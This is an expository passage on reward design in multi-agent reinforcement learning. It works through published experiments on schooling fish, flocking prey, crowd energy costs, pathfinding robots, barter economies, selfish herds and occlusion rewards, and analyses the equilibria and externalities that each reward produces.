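Hahn and colleagues suggested that the trained fish were stuck in an equilibrium like mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If all the others stay together, a fish that leaves is more likely to become the target. Their training method would preserve such an equilibrium, because only one fish learns at a time while the others keep their current policy. They also observed that the school moved off together as the predator approached, but some fish fell behind or veered away, and the predator caught one that had become separated.

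### Ten fish and two policies

In the 2020 follow-up, Hahn and colleagues tested the idea by mixing the two kinds of fish. They put ten fish in the original 40-by-40 square and varied how many fled by the TurnAway rule, while the rest followed the trained schooling policy. For each mixture they ran 100 episodes of 100,000 steps and recorded how long fish of each kind lived. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the average lifespan across all ten fish.

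| Fleeing | Schooling | Steps survived by a fleeing fish | Steps survived by a schooling fish | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 517 | 517 |
| 1 | 9 | 415 | 561 | 546 |
| 2 | 8 | 476 | 590 | 567 |
| 3 | 7 | 530 | 611 | 587 |
| 4 | 6 | 576 | 612 | 598 |
| 5 | 5 | 620 | 619 | 620 |
| 6 | 4 | 642 | 614 | 631 |
| 7 | 3 | 619 | 610 | 616 |
| 8 | 2 | 575 | 598 | 580 |
| 9 | 1 | 412 | 582 | 429 |
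| 10 | 0 | 183 | – | 183 |

A mixture is an equilibrium if no fish would survive longer by switching on its own, which would move it to the neighbouring row of the table. In the full school each fish lives 517 steps. A fish that deserts on its own lives only 415, so the full school is a Nash equilibrium.

The desertion helps the nine fish that stay, whose survival rises from 517 to 561 steps. Together they gain 9 × 44 = 396 steps, while the deserter loses 102. According to Hahn and colleagues, the deserter loses steps because a fish outside the school is easy prey. The others may gain because the predator spends time chasing the deserter, although the experiment did not measure this. The deserter's reward does not include the benefit to the others.

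Two fish that leave the school together live 476 steps each, less than the 517 they would live in the full school. If three leave together, they live 530 steps each and the seven that remain live 611, so all ten live longer. But this arrangement would not hold, because any one of the three could live 590 steps by rejoining the school while the other two stayed outside. Each of those two would then have the same reason to return, and all ten would be back in the full school.

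Average survival is highest, at 631 steps, when six fish flee and four school. This mixture is not stable either, because a schooling fish that starts to flee raises its survival from 614 to 619 steps. With seven fleeing and three schooling, no fish gains by switching. A fleeing fish that joined the school would drop from 619 to 614, and a schooling fish that left would drop from 610 to 575.

Hahn and colleagues confirmed with game-theory software that the full school and the seven-to-three mixture are both equilibria. The evidence for the full school is stronger, since a single agent that leaves it loses 102 steps. The evidence for the mixture depends on a difference of 5 steps between averages from a random simulation, so the exact stable mixture could easily be six-to-four or close to it.

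Every fish lives longer in the seven-to-three mixture than in the full school, by 102 steps if it flees and 93 if it schools. If the designer wants the fish to survive, the full school is a stable but worse outcome. The reward correctly measured each fish's own survival, so this outcome is not obviously due to a poor proxy, the usual starting point for a Goodhart failure.

Which equilibrium a group reaches can depend on how it starts, as in the stag hunt. If fish switch one at a time whenever they gain by it, a group with at most three fleeing fish returns to the full school, and a group with five or more ends with seven fleeing and three schooling. A group with exactly four can reach either outcome, because a fleeing fish would gain by rejoining the school (576 to 611) and a schooling fish would gain by leaving it (612 to 620).

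The training method gave all ten fish the same network, so they could not divide into these two types. As Hahn and colleagues note, the method could produce only the first or the last row of the table. The full school is far better, with 517 steps against 183. On these figures, training found the better of the two uniform outcomes but missed a mixture that it had no direct way to produce.

### Where the result stops holding

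When all ten fish fled, they lived 183 steps (last row), the worst outcome in the table. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 tests, in which fish that all fled had lived longest. It also rules out a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the ten would live longest if all of them fled. A fish that switched to schooling while the other nine fled would live 582 steps. The full school is still a social dilemma in the broader sense, because each fish does best by staying, but all ten would live longer if between three and eight of them left.

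Two differences between the experiments may explain the reversal. The earlier tests applied a policy trained with ten fish to larger groups, and Hahn and colleagues conclude that it performs less reliably outside its training setting. The rule for replacing lost fish also changed. New fish appeared at random positions in the earlier simulation, but in the mixed groups they appeared where the school was densest, so that they would not disturb it. The new rule may favour schooling, because a new schooling fish starts inside the group. The published comparisons do not separate the effects of the two changes.

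The size of the water also affects the outcome. In a square of 80 by 80 units, ten fleeing fish clearly outlived ten schooling fish. In a square of 20 by 20, the equilibria included one with four fish fleeing and six schooling. A designer who observed schooling at one density could not infer that it was stable, or good for the fish, at another.

The payoff table also compares only two policies, following the trained policy and turning away. A learner can choose a different turn in every situation, so some third policy might beat schooling even when the other nine fish school. The training makes this somewhat less likely, because it repeatedly searched for a better reply to a group whose behavior was held fixed. But the table alone shows an equilibrium only in the smaller game where each fish must choose one of those two policies.

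A different rule for the predator gave a result closer to Hamilton's frogs. In *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ivanov and Palamas (2022) trained prey against a predator that, when several prey were in view, chased the one that had entered its view last. The prey lost 1 point when caught, gained 0.5 for food and lost 0.5 for hitting a wall. The wall penalty was added because prey trained without it had learned to pick a corner and stay there for the rest of the episode. Ivanov and Palamas report that being in a group prolonged an individual's life without reducing the predator's overall success.

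This cannot be true of every individual at once. If the number of prey is constant and the predator catches them at the same rate, their average lifetime must stay the same. Grouping can then only shift captures from prey inside the group to prey outside it, and Ivanov and Palamas did observe that the predator most often caught prey that broke away. However, their paper is poor evidence on what causes grouping, because the results section describes grouping among prey with only local vision, while the conclusion attributes it to prey that could always see the predator.

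### Flocks without a programmed distraction

The environment may make grouping advantageous even if no reward term refers to it. In Hahn and colleagues' study, it did so because the predator chose at random among nearby fish. In other studies, the reward itself encourages grouping. *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (2019) trained agents to keep in contact with their neighbours. The paper described contact as a secondary goal that serves safety or feeding, and asked whether agents would also learn to align if the reward covered only those primary needs. Özgüler and Yıldız, in *Foraging Swarms as Nash Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, proved that a swarm can be the only Nash equilibrium among agents that each minimise their own effort. But each agent's cost function included an attraction to every other agent and a repulsion that kept them apart, so the swarm, though stable, was largely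 built into the cost functions.

In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) tried to produce swarming without building it into the rewards or the predators. Prey received −1 for contact with a predator, and the predator received +1. Neither reward depended on where the other prey were. The predators also learned their behavior and were not programmed to lose track of a target in a crowd.

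Three predators and ten prey trained together in a square with joined edges. The prey shared one policy and the predators another. Caught prey stayed in the square and lost points until they separated from the predator, which Li and colleagues compare to bleeding. They measured flocking in two ways over 2,000 training episodes.

Spacing was the average distance from each prey to its nearest neighbour, as a percentage of the largest distance possible in the square. It fell from 22% to about 19%. Ten points scattered at random would average about 23%, so the prey began with roughly random spacing and drew only somewhat closer together.

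Alignment was the average over the prey of cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between the headings of two neighbours. It is 1 when the two face the same way, 0 when they face in opposite directions, and on average 2/π, or about 0.64, when headings are random. Alignment rose from 0.65 to 0.82. If all neighbours differed by the same angle, that angle would have fallen from about 99 degrees to 70.

These figures are averages over whole episodes, including the time before the prey had gathered. Once flocks had formed, spacing fell to about 15% and alignment rose to 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees.

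When Li and colleagues trained prey without predators, neither measure changed. When they trained prey with predators and then removed the predators, the prey kept swimming in alignment. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prey were flocking, not just fleeing the same danger in parallel. The result shows that the trained policy aligns prey when no predator is present, but not that alignment made them safer, because the prey may have been repeating a habit from training in a new situation.

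The reward also included small movement penalties that the paper's title does not mention. At every step, each agent lost 0.01 times its forward acceleration and 0.1 times its rate of turning. These penalties alone did not produce flocks in training runs without predators. But Li and colleagues did not report training with predators and no movement penalties, so the turning penalty may have contributed to how straight and well aligned the flocks were.

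Prey flocked less when their field of view was reduced to one third the size of the environment, with spacing rising to about 20.5% and alignment falling to 0.75. Making predators faster than prey, in a ratio of 5 to 3, tightened the flocks slightly, to a spacing of 18% and an alignment of 0.85. Making prey faster by the same ratio reduced spacing further, to about 17%. Li and colleagues attribute this to faster prey being able to escape while keeping formation.

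The predators' behaviour resembled the distraction that Hahn and colleagues had programmed. In the scenes that Li and colleagues selected, a predator slowed down when its target merged with a flock, and predators often swam into the middle of a flock, scattered it and went after isolated prey. Li and colleagues do not report how much longer prey survived in a flock than outside one, so their examples do not establish whether grouping protected the prey.

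In a square with solid walls, the prey flocked much as before and collected along the edges. When Li and colleagues added a penalty of 0.1 points for touching a wall, the prey began to circle. No term rewarded circling, but it can let prey keep moving to escape a predator while staying away from the walls. In both tests, the predators followed a fixed rule of heading for the nearest prey, which sped up learning.

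### Where the prey gather

The capture penalty explains why prey avoid predators, but not why they end up beside one another. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied trained prey to find out how avoiding predators leads to grouping. The team included all three researchers from the 2023 paper and gave the prey the same rewards, including the small penalties for movement.

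Their main tool was a virtual prey that the real animals could not see, so placing it did not affect what they did. They placed it at each point in the square, fed the trained policy what a prey would observe from there, and recorded how sharply the prey would turn. This gave a map of the policy's responses across the square at one moment.

On the map, the turning response changed abruptly along the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides the square into zones according to which predator is nearest. Prey on opposite sides of a boundary had to turn in opposite directions to escape. Mi and colleagues measured how quickly the response changed from place to place and found a value of about 40 near the boundaries and less than 5 elsewhere.

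The real prey, which began scattered, converged on this boundary and moved along it. Any that left it soon returned. With the predators held still, the prey stayed about 0.05 units from the boundary on average, compared with about 0.10 for three rule-based flocking models, including Reynolds's. When the predators moved, the boundary moved with them and the prey followed it. The prey fell further behind and took longer to recover when the predators were twice as fast as the prey.

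This suggests a way for a flock to form without any prey benefiting from its neighbours. Each prey moves away from the nearest predator. If it goes too far, another predator becomes the nearest and the prey turns back. Prey from both sides therefore collect close together along the same narrow line, often swimming in the same direction. Hahn and colleagues reported similar behaviour in the 2019 simulation. The fish formed lines where swimming further would have brought them back towards the predator across the joined edges, and circulated there until the predator came their way.

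Hamilton's domains of danger are also Voronoi zones, but they are drawn around the prey instead of the predators. His frogs move closer to others because a neighbour provides cover. Prey on the boundary between predators' zones may have neighbours only because they all retreated to the same place.

Mi and colleagues also retrained the prey with parts of their observations missing, and tested the results with 20 random seeds. Prey that could not observe their neighbours' headings still aligned and grouped, so they did not need to copy one another's direction as Boids do. A shared escape route would explain their alignment. But when Mi and colleagues removed relative positions, the coordination disappeared. They do not specify whether they removed the positions of the other prey, the predators or both. If they removed only those of the other prey, the result would suggest that neighbours matter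 after all. If they also removed those of the predators, the prey could not have found the boundary, and the result would be consistent with either explanation.

The circling within walls was easier to isolate. Mi and colleagues made every prey falsely observe a predator at its own position, which removed any information about which way to flee. The prey still swam in a stable circle and kept off the walls, where the network's estimate of future reward was lower than where they swam. Circling therefore did not depend on where the predators were, as long as the prey behaved as though one were close.

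Hahn and colleagues tested their school by making a single prey follow a solitary policy and comparing how often the predators caught it. The same test could be applied to the open-water flocks. If prey gather because neighbours protect them, the solitary prey should be caught more often. If they gather because they share a refuge, a prey that uses the refuge and ignores the others should be caught about as often as the rest. Neither Li and colleagues nor Mi and colleagues report such a test, so their flocks could be equilibria, good or bad, or just habits that the prey learned in training.

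## Movement and crowding penalties

The prey that Li and colleagues trained lost a little reward whenever they sped up or turned. Designers add such penalties to save energy, smooth an agent's path or stop it from wandering. For a single agent, a penalty on each move makes the shorter of two routes better and makes some goals not worth reaching.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a shelf, loses 0.5 points for each step and loses nothing for waiting. Without discounting, the trip has a positive return if the shelf is fewer than 20 steps away. With γ = 0.95, the return is positive only up to 14 steps, because the reward comes at the end and is discounted more than the penalties for earlier steps. A robot that starts 15 steps away therefore maximizes its return by staying where it is.

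In a shared warehouse, a robot that stays idle because its trip isn't worth the movement penalty is also an obstacle. If it stands in a corridor, a second robot whose shelf is 12 steps away may need 4 extra steps to get around it, and then the second robot's trip isn't worth making either. This is an externality of the first robot's decision to stay put.

### Energy costs in simulated crowds

Film and game studios use simulated crowds, and they want the figures to walk roughly as people do. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to achieve this by making agents save energy. In their basic model, a walker moving at v metres per second uses, per kilogram of body mass in a time step Δt,

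E = (e_s + e_w v²)Δt

with typical values e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26. The first term is the energy used at rest and the second is the cost of moving. The speed that uses least energy per metre is √(e_s/e_w), about 1.33 metres per second, which is close to the pace that people choose. At that speed the two terms are equal, so a walker uses exactly twice as much energy per second as someone standing still.

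Kwiatkowski and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious reward, −E, fails. Early in training, an agent moves at random and rarely reaches its goal. It incurs the resting penalty until time runs out whatever it does, so it can reduce only the penalty for moving. It therefore learns to stand still before discovering that reaching the goal would end the penalties.

The second reason applies even to an agent that knows the way. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, standing still forever has a discounted penalty of 0.223/(1 − 0.99) = 22.3 units. Walking at 1.33 metres per second doubles the penalty per step, so the total is lower only if the trip takes fewer than 69 steps, or about 9 metres. Walking more slowly extends this range a little, but beyond 11 metres no steady speed gives a lower total penalty than standing still.

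Their remedy was to add a reward for approaching the goal. For an agent walking straight towards it, the total reward per second becomes

−e_s − e_w v² + 2√(e_s e_w) v = −(√e_s − √e_w v)²

which is zero at the most efficient speed and negative at every other speed, including zero. An agent that walks at the efficient speed loses nothing at any step, so discounting cannot make another speed better. The added term is the change in distance to the goal, without the factor γ that potential-based shaping requires. That mismatch would normally be a mistake, but here it helps, because the designers wanted to minimise undiscounted energy and the discounted reward was already a distortion of it.

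The experiments used crowds of 20 to 50 agents, with a limit of 200 steps. The table gives average scores from eight training runs, where lower is better. All three rewards also included a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions. In two-stage training, agents first learned from the approach reward and a penalty for speeding, then switched to saving energy.

| Scenario | Energy cost without approach reward | Energy cost with approach reward | Two-stage training |
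|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a circle | 460 | 75 | 58 |
| Two streams crossing | 454 | 74 | 66 |
| Opposing streams in a corridor | 451 | 96 | 78 |
| Waiting for a moving obstacle | 463 | 85 | 111 |
| Passing through a narrow gap | 460 | 106 | 95 |

The scores in the first column are for crowds that stood still. Most of each score is a penalty for not finishing, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues added to the evaluation so that agents could not do well by stopping midway. They estimated the energy that the rest of the walk would take at the agent's average speed so far, treating any speed below 0.1 metres per second as 0.1. Without this penalty, the motionless crowd would have ranked first, because standing still for the full 20 seconds uses about 45 units of energy at the typical value of e_s, while agents that had learned to cross the circle used about 50 by the basic formula.

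A milder penalty, also tried during training, equalled the energy needed to walk the remaining distance on a clear path at the most efficient speed, or about 3.35 units per metre. In a dense crowd, an agent uses more energy because it has to slow down, swerve and speed up again, so it may save energy by walking part of the way and stopping where the crowd begins. Testing the penalty on a single agent would not reveal this problem. The simulation removed agents that reached their goals, but agents that stopped short stayed in the way of others.

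A further test on the circle isolated the effect of discounting. Crowds that had already learned to reach their goals were then trained on the energy cost alone. With γ = 0.99 they soon stood still for whole episodes, but with γ = 1 they kept walking as efficiently as the crowds from the two-stage training.

Standing still was sometimes the right choice. In the scenario with a moving obstacle, agents trained on energy from the start waited for it to pass or followed behind it. Agents that had first learned to hurry tried to get in front of it, and the second stage of training did not fully correct this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that one reward that penalized agents for departing from a preferred speed led them to lengthen their routes instead of slowing down. It did worst at the narrow gap, with a score of 277, perhaps because agents there need to wait their turn.

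### Robots that park in the way

In multi-agent path-finding, each robot on a grid has its own goal square, and the task is complete when all the robots are on their goals at once. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) uses individual rewards to train robots for this task. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of rewards.

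| Event | Reward in 2018 | Reward in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one square | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Waiting away from the goal | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Resting on the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Colliding with another robot | −2 | −2 |
| Blocking others | −2 | −1 for each robot blocked |
| All robots on their goals | +20 | none |

To encourage exploration, the 2018 rewards penalized waiting more than moving, and training converged poorly without this difference. But robots received no penalty for waiting at their goals. In an earlier version without the blocking penalty, robots hurried to their goals and never left, even when they were blocking other robots. Sartoretti and colleagues point out that making way would have ended the episode sooner and given every robot more reward.

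The rewards may explain why the robots didn't learn this. A parked robot that steps aside, waits one step and returns loses 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1 points. If this lets the last robot in and everyone soon gets 20 points, the parked robot gains by moving, so parking is not an equilibrium and the robots have failed to learn the better reply. But with γ = 0.95, a bonus that comes 60 steps later is worth only 0.9 points now, less than the robot loses by moving. And if two robots are each blocking someone, neither can earn the bonus by moving alone. Parking can then be a best reply to the other robots' behaviour, even though all of them would do better if they made way together.

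Sartoretti and colleagues first tried giving robots within sight of one another a joint reward, which made no noticeable difference. They then penalized a robot 2 points for staying on its goal while blocking another. To detect blocking, the program computes a robot's shortest path, then recomputes it with each other robot removed in turn. If removing one shortens the path by more than 10 steps, that robot counts as blocking. Like a difference reward, this test compares the situation with and without one agent. With the penalty, a robot loses more reward from a single step of blocking than from the whole detour, so leaving the goal is better even if the final bonus is far away.

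The penalty was one of three changes. The robots also imitated a central planner in half of their training episodes and trained more often in small, cluttered worlds. Removing any of the three changes made the final policy worse or prevented learning. Even with all three, the robots began to struggle when more than 8 of them shared a small world dense with obstacles, where a central planner could handle 64. In a large open world, the learned policy could handle 1,024 robots.

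He et al. studied the blocking that remains when robots are already penalized for it. They put two robots at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide, each starting on the other's goal. In 80% of runs the corridor had recesses where one robot could let the other pass, and in the rest the map was shaped like a letter I. With an updated version of PRIMAL, the robots reached about 1.7 of the 2 goals on average. He et al. explain this by saying the robots reached both goals on every map with recesses and one on every I-shaped map. That would give an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the robots must sometimes have done worse.

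They blame parameter sharing, because robots with the same policy tend to act alike when they see mirror images of one situation. In their own system, SYLPH, each robot learns from

cos Z × (its own reward) + sin Z × (its partner's reward)

where the partner is the robot whose route conflicts most with its own. The angle Z runs from 0°, which ignores the partner, to 45°, which weights both rewards equally. A robot learns to choose Z as it goes, so two copies of one network can take different roles and one can give way. This system reached both goals in the corridor test.

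Eight robots in a maze blocked one another 27.2 times per run under the updated PRIMAL, despite its blocking penalty. Such a penalty can therefore leave a lot of blocking in place, at least where corridors are long and robots have few ways round each other. A change to the network's architecture reduced the number of blockages to 14.5, adding the choice of Z reduced it to 1.7, and a new rule for settling imminent collisions reduced it to 0.5. The average number of goals reached rose from 7.4 to 8.0.

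### A flock at rest

A charge for acceleration can also leave a whole group motionless. Perrin, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way*, studied flocking as a mean field game. This is a model of a population so large that no single agent affects it, in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of positions and velocities. In their simplest example an agent with velocity v and acceleration u receives

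r = −‖v − v̄‖² − ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

where v̄ is the average velocity of the crowd. The first term rewards alignment, the second charges for acceleration and the third rewards speed.

The third term, the speed term, was not in the original flocking model. Without it, the highest possible reward is zero, and agents get that reward whenever they all keep the same constant velocity, even if that velocity is zero. Perrin and colleagues added the term to prevent what they call a degenerate solution, in which the whole crowd sits motionless at one point. They give this as their reason for adding the term, not as the result of a training run.

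Multiplying out the squares shows what the new term does:

r = 2v·v̄ − ‖v̄‖² − ‖u‖²

If the crowd is at rest, v̄ is zero and an agent that sets off alone gains nothing, because its reward for speed equals its penalty for moving differently from the crowd. It is also penalized for accelerating. The motionless crowd is therefore still an equilibrium. But if the crowd drifts even slightly in some direction, each agent gains by moving faster that way, which speeds up the drift. With a much larger weight on speed, an agent would gain by setting off alone from a resting crowd.

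The simulation limited each of the two velocity components to between −1 and 1, so the drift ends at one of four diagonal velocities. Perrin and colleagues list these as the obvious remaining equilibria. Training ended at one of the four at random when the starting velocities had no overall direction, and at the matching equilibrium when they did have one.

In a second example, the coefficient β determined whether the flock could split. Agents were drawn to either of two parallel lines, and β set how quickly the pressure to align weakened with distance. With β = 0, agents aligned with the whole population, and the groups on the two lines always moved in the same direction. With β = 100, they aligned mainly with near neighbours, and the two groups could travel in opposite directions.

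### The price of a step in a barter economy

Movement costs can also change how agents deal with one another at a distance. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), ten agents gathered, ate and exchanged fruit on a grid for 1,000 steps. Half were apple farmers, who picked apples easily but had only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas from a ripe tree. They earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. The other half were banana farmers, with the reverse skills and rewards, so both groups could gain from trade.

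Agents lost 0.25 points each time they moved to a new square. Johanson and colleagues included this penalty to make production respond to prices. Without it, an apple farmer should pick every apple it can, whether an apple buys one banana or three. The penalty makes distant apples worth fetching only when the price of apples is high.

To see whether agents behaved this way, the researchers varied how common each kind of tree was, trained a new population for each setting, and compared the price of apples with the number produced.

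| Cost per move | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apple production hardly changed with the price |
| 0.25 | Production responded slightly to the price |
| 1 | Trade largely disappeared, and agents grew apples to eat themselves |

Trade could still be profitable at the highest movement penalty. An apple farmer that swaps an apple for a banana earns 8 points instead of 1, and the extra 7 points would offset seven additional moves, even at 1 point each. Trading partners needed only to come within four squares of each other. In another test with the same penalty, agents learned to trade reliably on a grid with a marketplace that stayed in one spot and always made the same offer.

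Johanson and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of trade to the difficulty of exploring together. To discover bartering, two agents must be close to each other, carry the right fruit and make compatible offers at the same time. A high movement penalty presumably makes such meetings rarer while both are still learning. If so, the agents failed to learn to trade, although the marketplace test also gave them a much easier trading partner. Johanson and colleagues did not test penalties between 0.25 and 1, so the penalty at which trade breaks down is unknown.

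Johanson and colleagues penalized hunger by taking 1 point per step from agents that had not eaten for 30 steps. When they removed this penalty, agents earned less in total and almost never traded. With no reason to keep spare fruit, agents ate what they picked straight away and had nothing to offer. They also spent more time gathering the fruit they preferred to eat, which they were bad at picking. Agents trained with the penalty almost entirely avoided it, so a designer who looked only at their final rewards might have judged it unnecessary.

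Agents in the same economy faced a version of the trap that stopped the simulated pedestrians. An agent that never moved or ate scored −970, and one that wandered without eating scored even lower. With an older learning algorithm, only 8 of 16 agents ever scored above −970.

### Crowding penalties and rotating herds

Penalties for closeness can set a group moving in patterns that no term describes. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter and colleagues trained 100 simulated animals to compete for safety as in Hamilton's selfish herd. Each animal was a disc of diameter σ, and its exposure was the area A of its domain of danger, cut off at a distance of 10σ. Its reward for safety was

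r_SHH = (A_max − A)/(A_max − A_min)

where A_min is the area of the disc itself and A_max is the largest area that the cut-off allows. The value rises from 0 for a fully exposed animal to 1 for one with no ground beyond its own body. A second term penalised closeness to the nearest neighbour, at distance d:

r_prox = −c[1 − tanh((d − d₀)/2)]

with c = 0.375. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the penalty is exactly 0.375 when the neighbour is at distance d₀ and fades to nothing as the neighbour moves away.

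A_max − A_min is about 313σ², so reducing exposure by 10σ² adds only 0.03 to the reward. Spacing therefore matters more than exposure for an animal surrounded by others, whose area is already small. Exposure matters mainly at the edge of the herd, where an animal's area can extend outwards to the cut-off.

Each simulated animal saw how crowded each of the five sectors ahead of it was and chose to go straight, turn left, turn right or stand still. Neither moving nor standing still carried a penalty. After about 9 million individual actions in training, the animals gathered into a dense group, as Hamilton's argument predicts. In earlier simulations with hand-written rules, the animals had usually stopped moving once they formed a group, but the trained animals kept moving.

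Monter and colleagues measured rotation on a scale where 0 means no overall rotation and 1 means every animal circles the centre in the same direction. With d₀ = 1.0σ, the group scored about 0.6 and turned around a single centre. With d₀ = 1.5σ, it scored about 0.1, and several small whirlpools formed and moved around inside it. No term rewarded rotation, and Monter and colleagues attribute it to a balance between the pull inwards from the exposed edge and the penalty for crowding, which together keep animals at a preferred distance from their neighbours as they keep moving.

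A difference of half a body width in one coefficient thus changed the pattern of the whole group. Tests on a single animal could not have predicted this, because an animal alone always has the maximum area and no neighbour, so both terms are zero and every policy earns the same reward. Such tests show only part of the effect of the other penalties. A lone robot never blocks anyone, and a test with one apple farmer can show whether apples are worth picking at a given movement penalty, but not whether agents will still trade.

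The animals also came to share the danger almost equally over time, although the reward had no term for fairness. At any moment, those at the edge were more exposed than those in the middle. But when Monter and colleagues averaged each animal's exposure over more than about 500 time steps, the averages were nearly the same for all 100. An animal that reaches the centre cannot stay there, because its exposure also depends on where its neighbours go. It has to respond as they move, and in time every animal passes through both the centre and the edge. The result persisted when the researchers changed the animals' field of vision, increased the noise in their movements or let them see through one another.

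All the animals shared one policy, and identical animals that keep mixing will have equal average exposure in the long run. The experiment therefore does not rule out that an animal with a different policy could keep a safer place. Equal average exposure also does not mean lower exposure, and a predator that attacks once, early on, could still reach some animals much more easily than others.

A herd can also become less safe for everyone when its members block each other's movement. Yang and Schmickl (2019), in *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds*, used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Their animals lived on a grid and could move only into an empty square. In each generation, the animals with the least cover from neighbours died, and offspring of the survivors replaced them.

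By the 200th generation the animals had formed large, stationary herds, where the animals inside had 7 or 8 neighbours. Animals at the edge could not push their way in, and over the following generations they evolved to keep moving along the border. This exposed the animals behind them, which then moved too. After 1,000 generations the herds had become long, drifting bands in which each animal had about 2 neighbours. Average cover had fallen even though selection favoured animals with more cover than their rivals.

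Yang and Schmickl then gave an animal at the edge some chance of swapping places with one further in. When this chance was 50% or more, only still herds were stable, with mostly 4 or 5 neighbours per animal. Between zero and 50%, evolution could end in either the still herd or the drifting one, depending on chance. Judged by cover, the drifting herd is the worse of these two stable outcomes. Because survival depended only on cover, constant movement carried no penalty. A movement penalty might have slowed the competition for cover, as it can when agents compete for a clear view.

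## Occlusion costs and rewards for seeing

Occlusion occurs when one body hides something from another, as when a drone hovers between a camera and the person it is filming. A designer can bring it into an agent's individual reward in three ways:

- a cost for being blocked, which an agent pays when something hides its target
- a cost for blocking others, which an agent pays when its own body hides the target from a teammate
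- a reward for information seen, which an agent earns for each target or each new view that its sensors pick up.

A penalty for being blocked leaves an externality, because the agent that blocks another's view isn't penalized. A penalty for blocking others instead falls on the agent that caused the loss. Rewarding agents for the information they see leaves the same externality whenever one agent can improve its view by getting in front of another.

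### A constructed race for a clear view

In a hypothetical example, two robots stand side by side and watch the same object. If one steps forward, it gains 3 points for its view and loses 1 point for moving, while the other robot loses 3 points for its view. If both step forward, each sees as much as before but loses 1 point for moving.

| | Robot 2 stays | Robot 2 steps forward |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 stays** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
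| **Robot 1 steps forward** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Stepping forward is better for robot 1 whatever robot 2 does, since it gets 2 instead of 0 if robot 2 stays and −1 instead of −3 if robot 2 steps. The same is true for robot 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to step, although both would do better if they stayed. This is a social dilemma like the one in the corridor. If the robots had room for ten such steps, they would take all ten, and each would end up with its original view and 10 fewer points.

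A designer who notices that the robots often lose their view might increase the weight on occlusion, but that would strengthen the robots' incentive to race forward. Doubling the value of the view raises the gain from stepping forward from 2 points to 5.

A movement cost above 3 would end the race, because each step would lose more reward than it gains. But it would also stop any useful move worth less than the cost. Suppose a robot could earn 2 more points for what it sees by stepping out from behind a pillar, without blocking anyone. With a movement cost of 1, it would gain 1 point overall, but with a cost of 3.5 it would lose 1.5 points, so it would stay behind the pillar.

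Penalizing the blocker by the 3 points it takes from the other robot removes the motive for the race without discouraging the useful move. Stepping forward now leaves a robot 1 point worse off than staying, whatever the other does, while stepping out from behind the pillar still gains a point. Any penalty above 2 points would be enough in this example. The penalty of 1 point per blocked robot that He and colleagues used for obstructing paths would be too small, since a robot would still gain a point by stepping forward.

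The charge also has to be based on the right loss. Suppose a program compares each robot's current view with the view it had at the start. When both robots have stepped forward, the program finds no loss and charges neither. A robot that stayed back alone would lose 3 points instead of 1, so both stepping is still an equilibrium. Both staying is now an equilibrium too, but robots that begin by choosing at random would not reach it, because staying averages −1.5 points and stepping averages −1. To avoid this, the program has to compare robot 2's view with what it would have been if robot 1 had stayed, as a difference reward would.

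### Visibility terms in trained teams

There is very little direct evidence on what occlusion terms do in learned rewards. A direct test would train agents that can block one another's view, with and without a reward for each agent's own view, and compare the results. The closest published experiments each lack at least one part of this test.

In the closest study, *Proactive Multi-Camera Collaboration For 3D Human Pose Estimation*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained moving cameras in simulation to reconstruct a person's pose while up to five other people walked around and got in the way. A shared reward based on the accuracy of the reconstruction falls for every camera when one is blocked. Ci and colleagues instead rewarded each camera for its own contribution, which they calculated by adding the camera to every possible subset of the others and taking a fixed-weight average of the improvements.

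Suppose two cameras with clear views score 0.9 together, adding a blocked third camera lowers the score to 0.6, and pairing the blocked camera with either of the others scores 0. Under the shared reward, all three receive 0.6. Under the contribution reward, which Ci and colleagues multiply by the number of cameras, the two clear cameras receive 1.05 each and the blocked one receives −0.3, which gives it a much stronger incentive to move.

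The trained cameras spread out and rose above the crowd. With three cameras, the average error in joint position was 56.7 millimetres, compared with 71.6 for cameras trained on the shared reward and 70.0 for cameras following a hand-written rule that kept them in a triangle. The best system had also learned to predict how people and cameras would move, so the contribution reward may account for only part of the improvement.

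In this experiment pedestrians did the blocking, so there was no race between the cameras. The contribution reward would not necessarily prevent one, because it leaves a camera's picture out of the calculation but does not remove its body from the scene. If a camera hovered in front of a teammate, the teammate's picture would be just as obstructed in the comparison, so the reward would not directly penalize the first camera for the obstruction.

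*Collisionless Pattern Discovery in Robot Swarms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) simulated groups of 6 to 10 opaque, disc-shaped robots that blocked one another's view. The robots had to gather without colliding, and part of the reward counted how many neighbours each robot could see in full. A single policy set the velocities of all the robots and received the total reward, so no robot could gain by blocking another's view. Sharma and colleagues do not report any training without the visibility term, so its effect on the final patterns is unknown.

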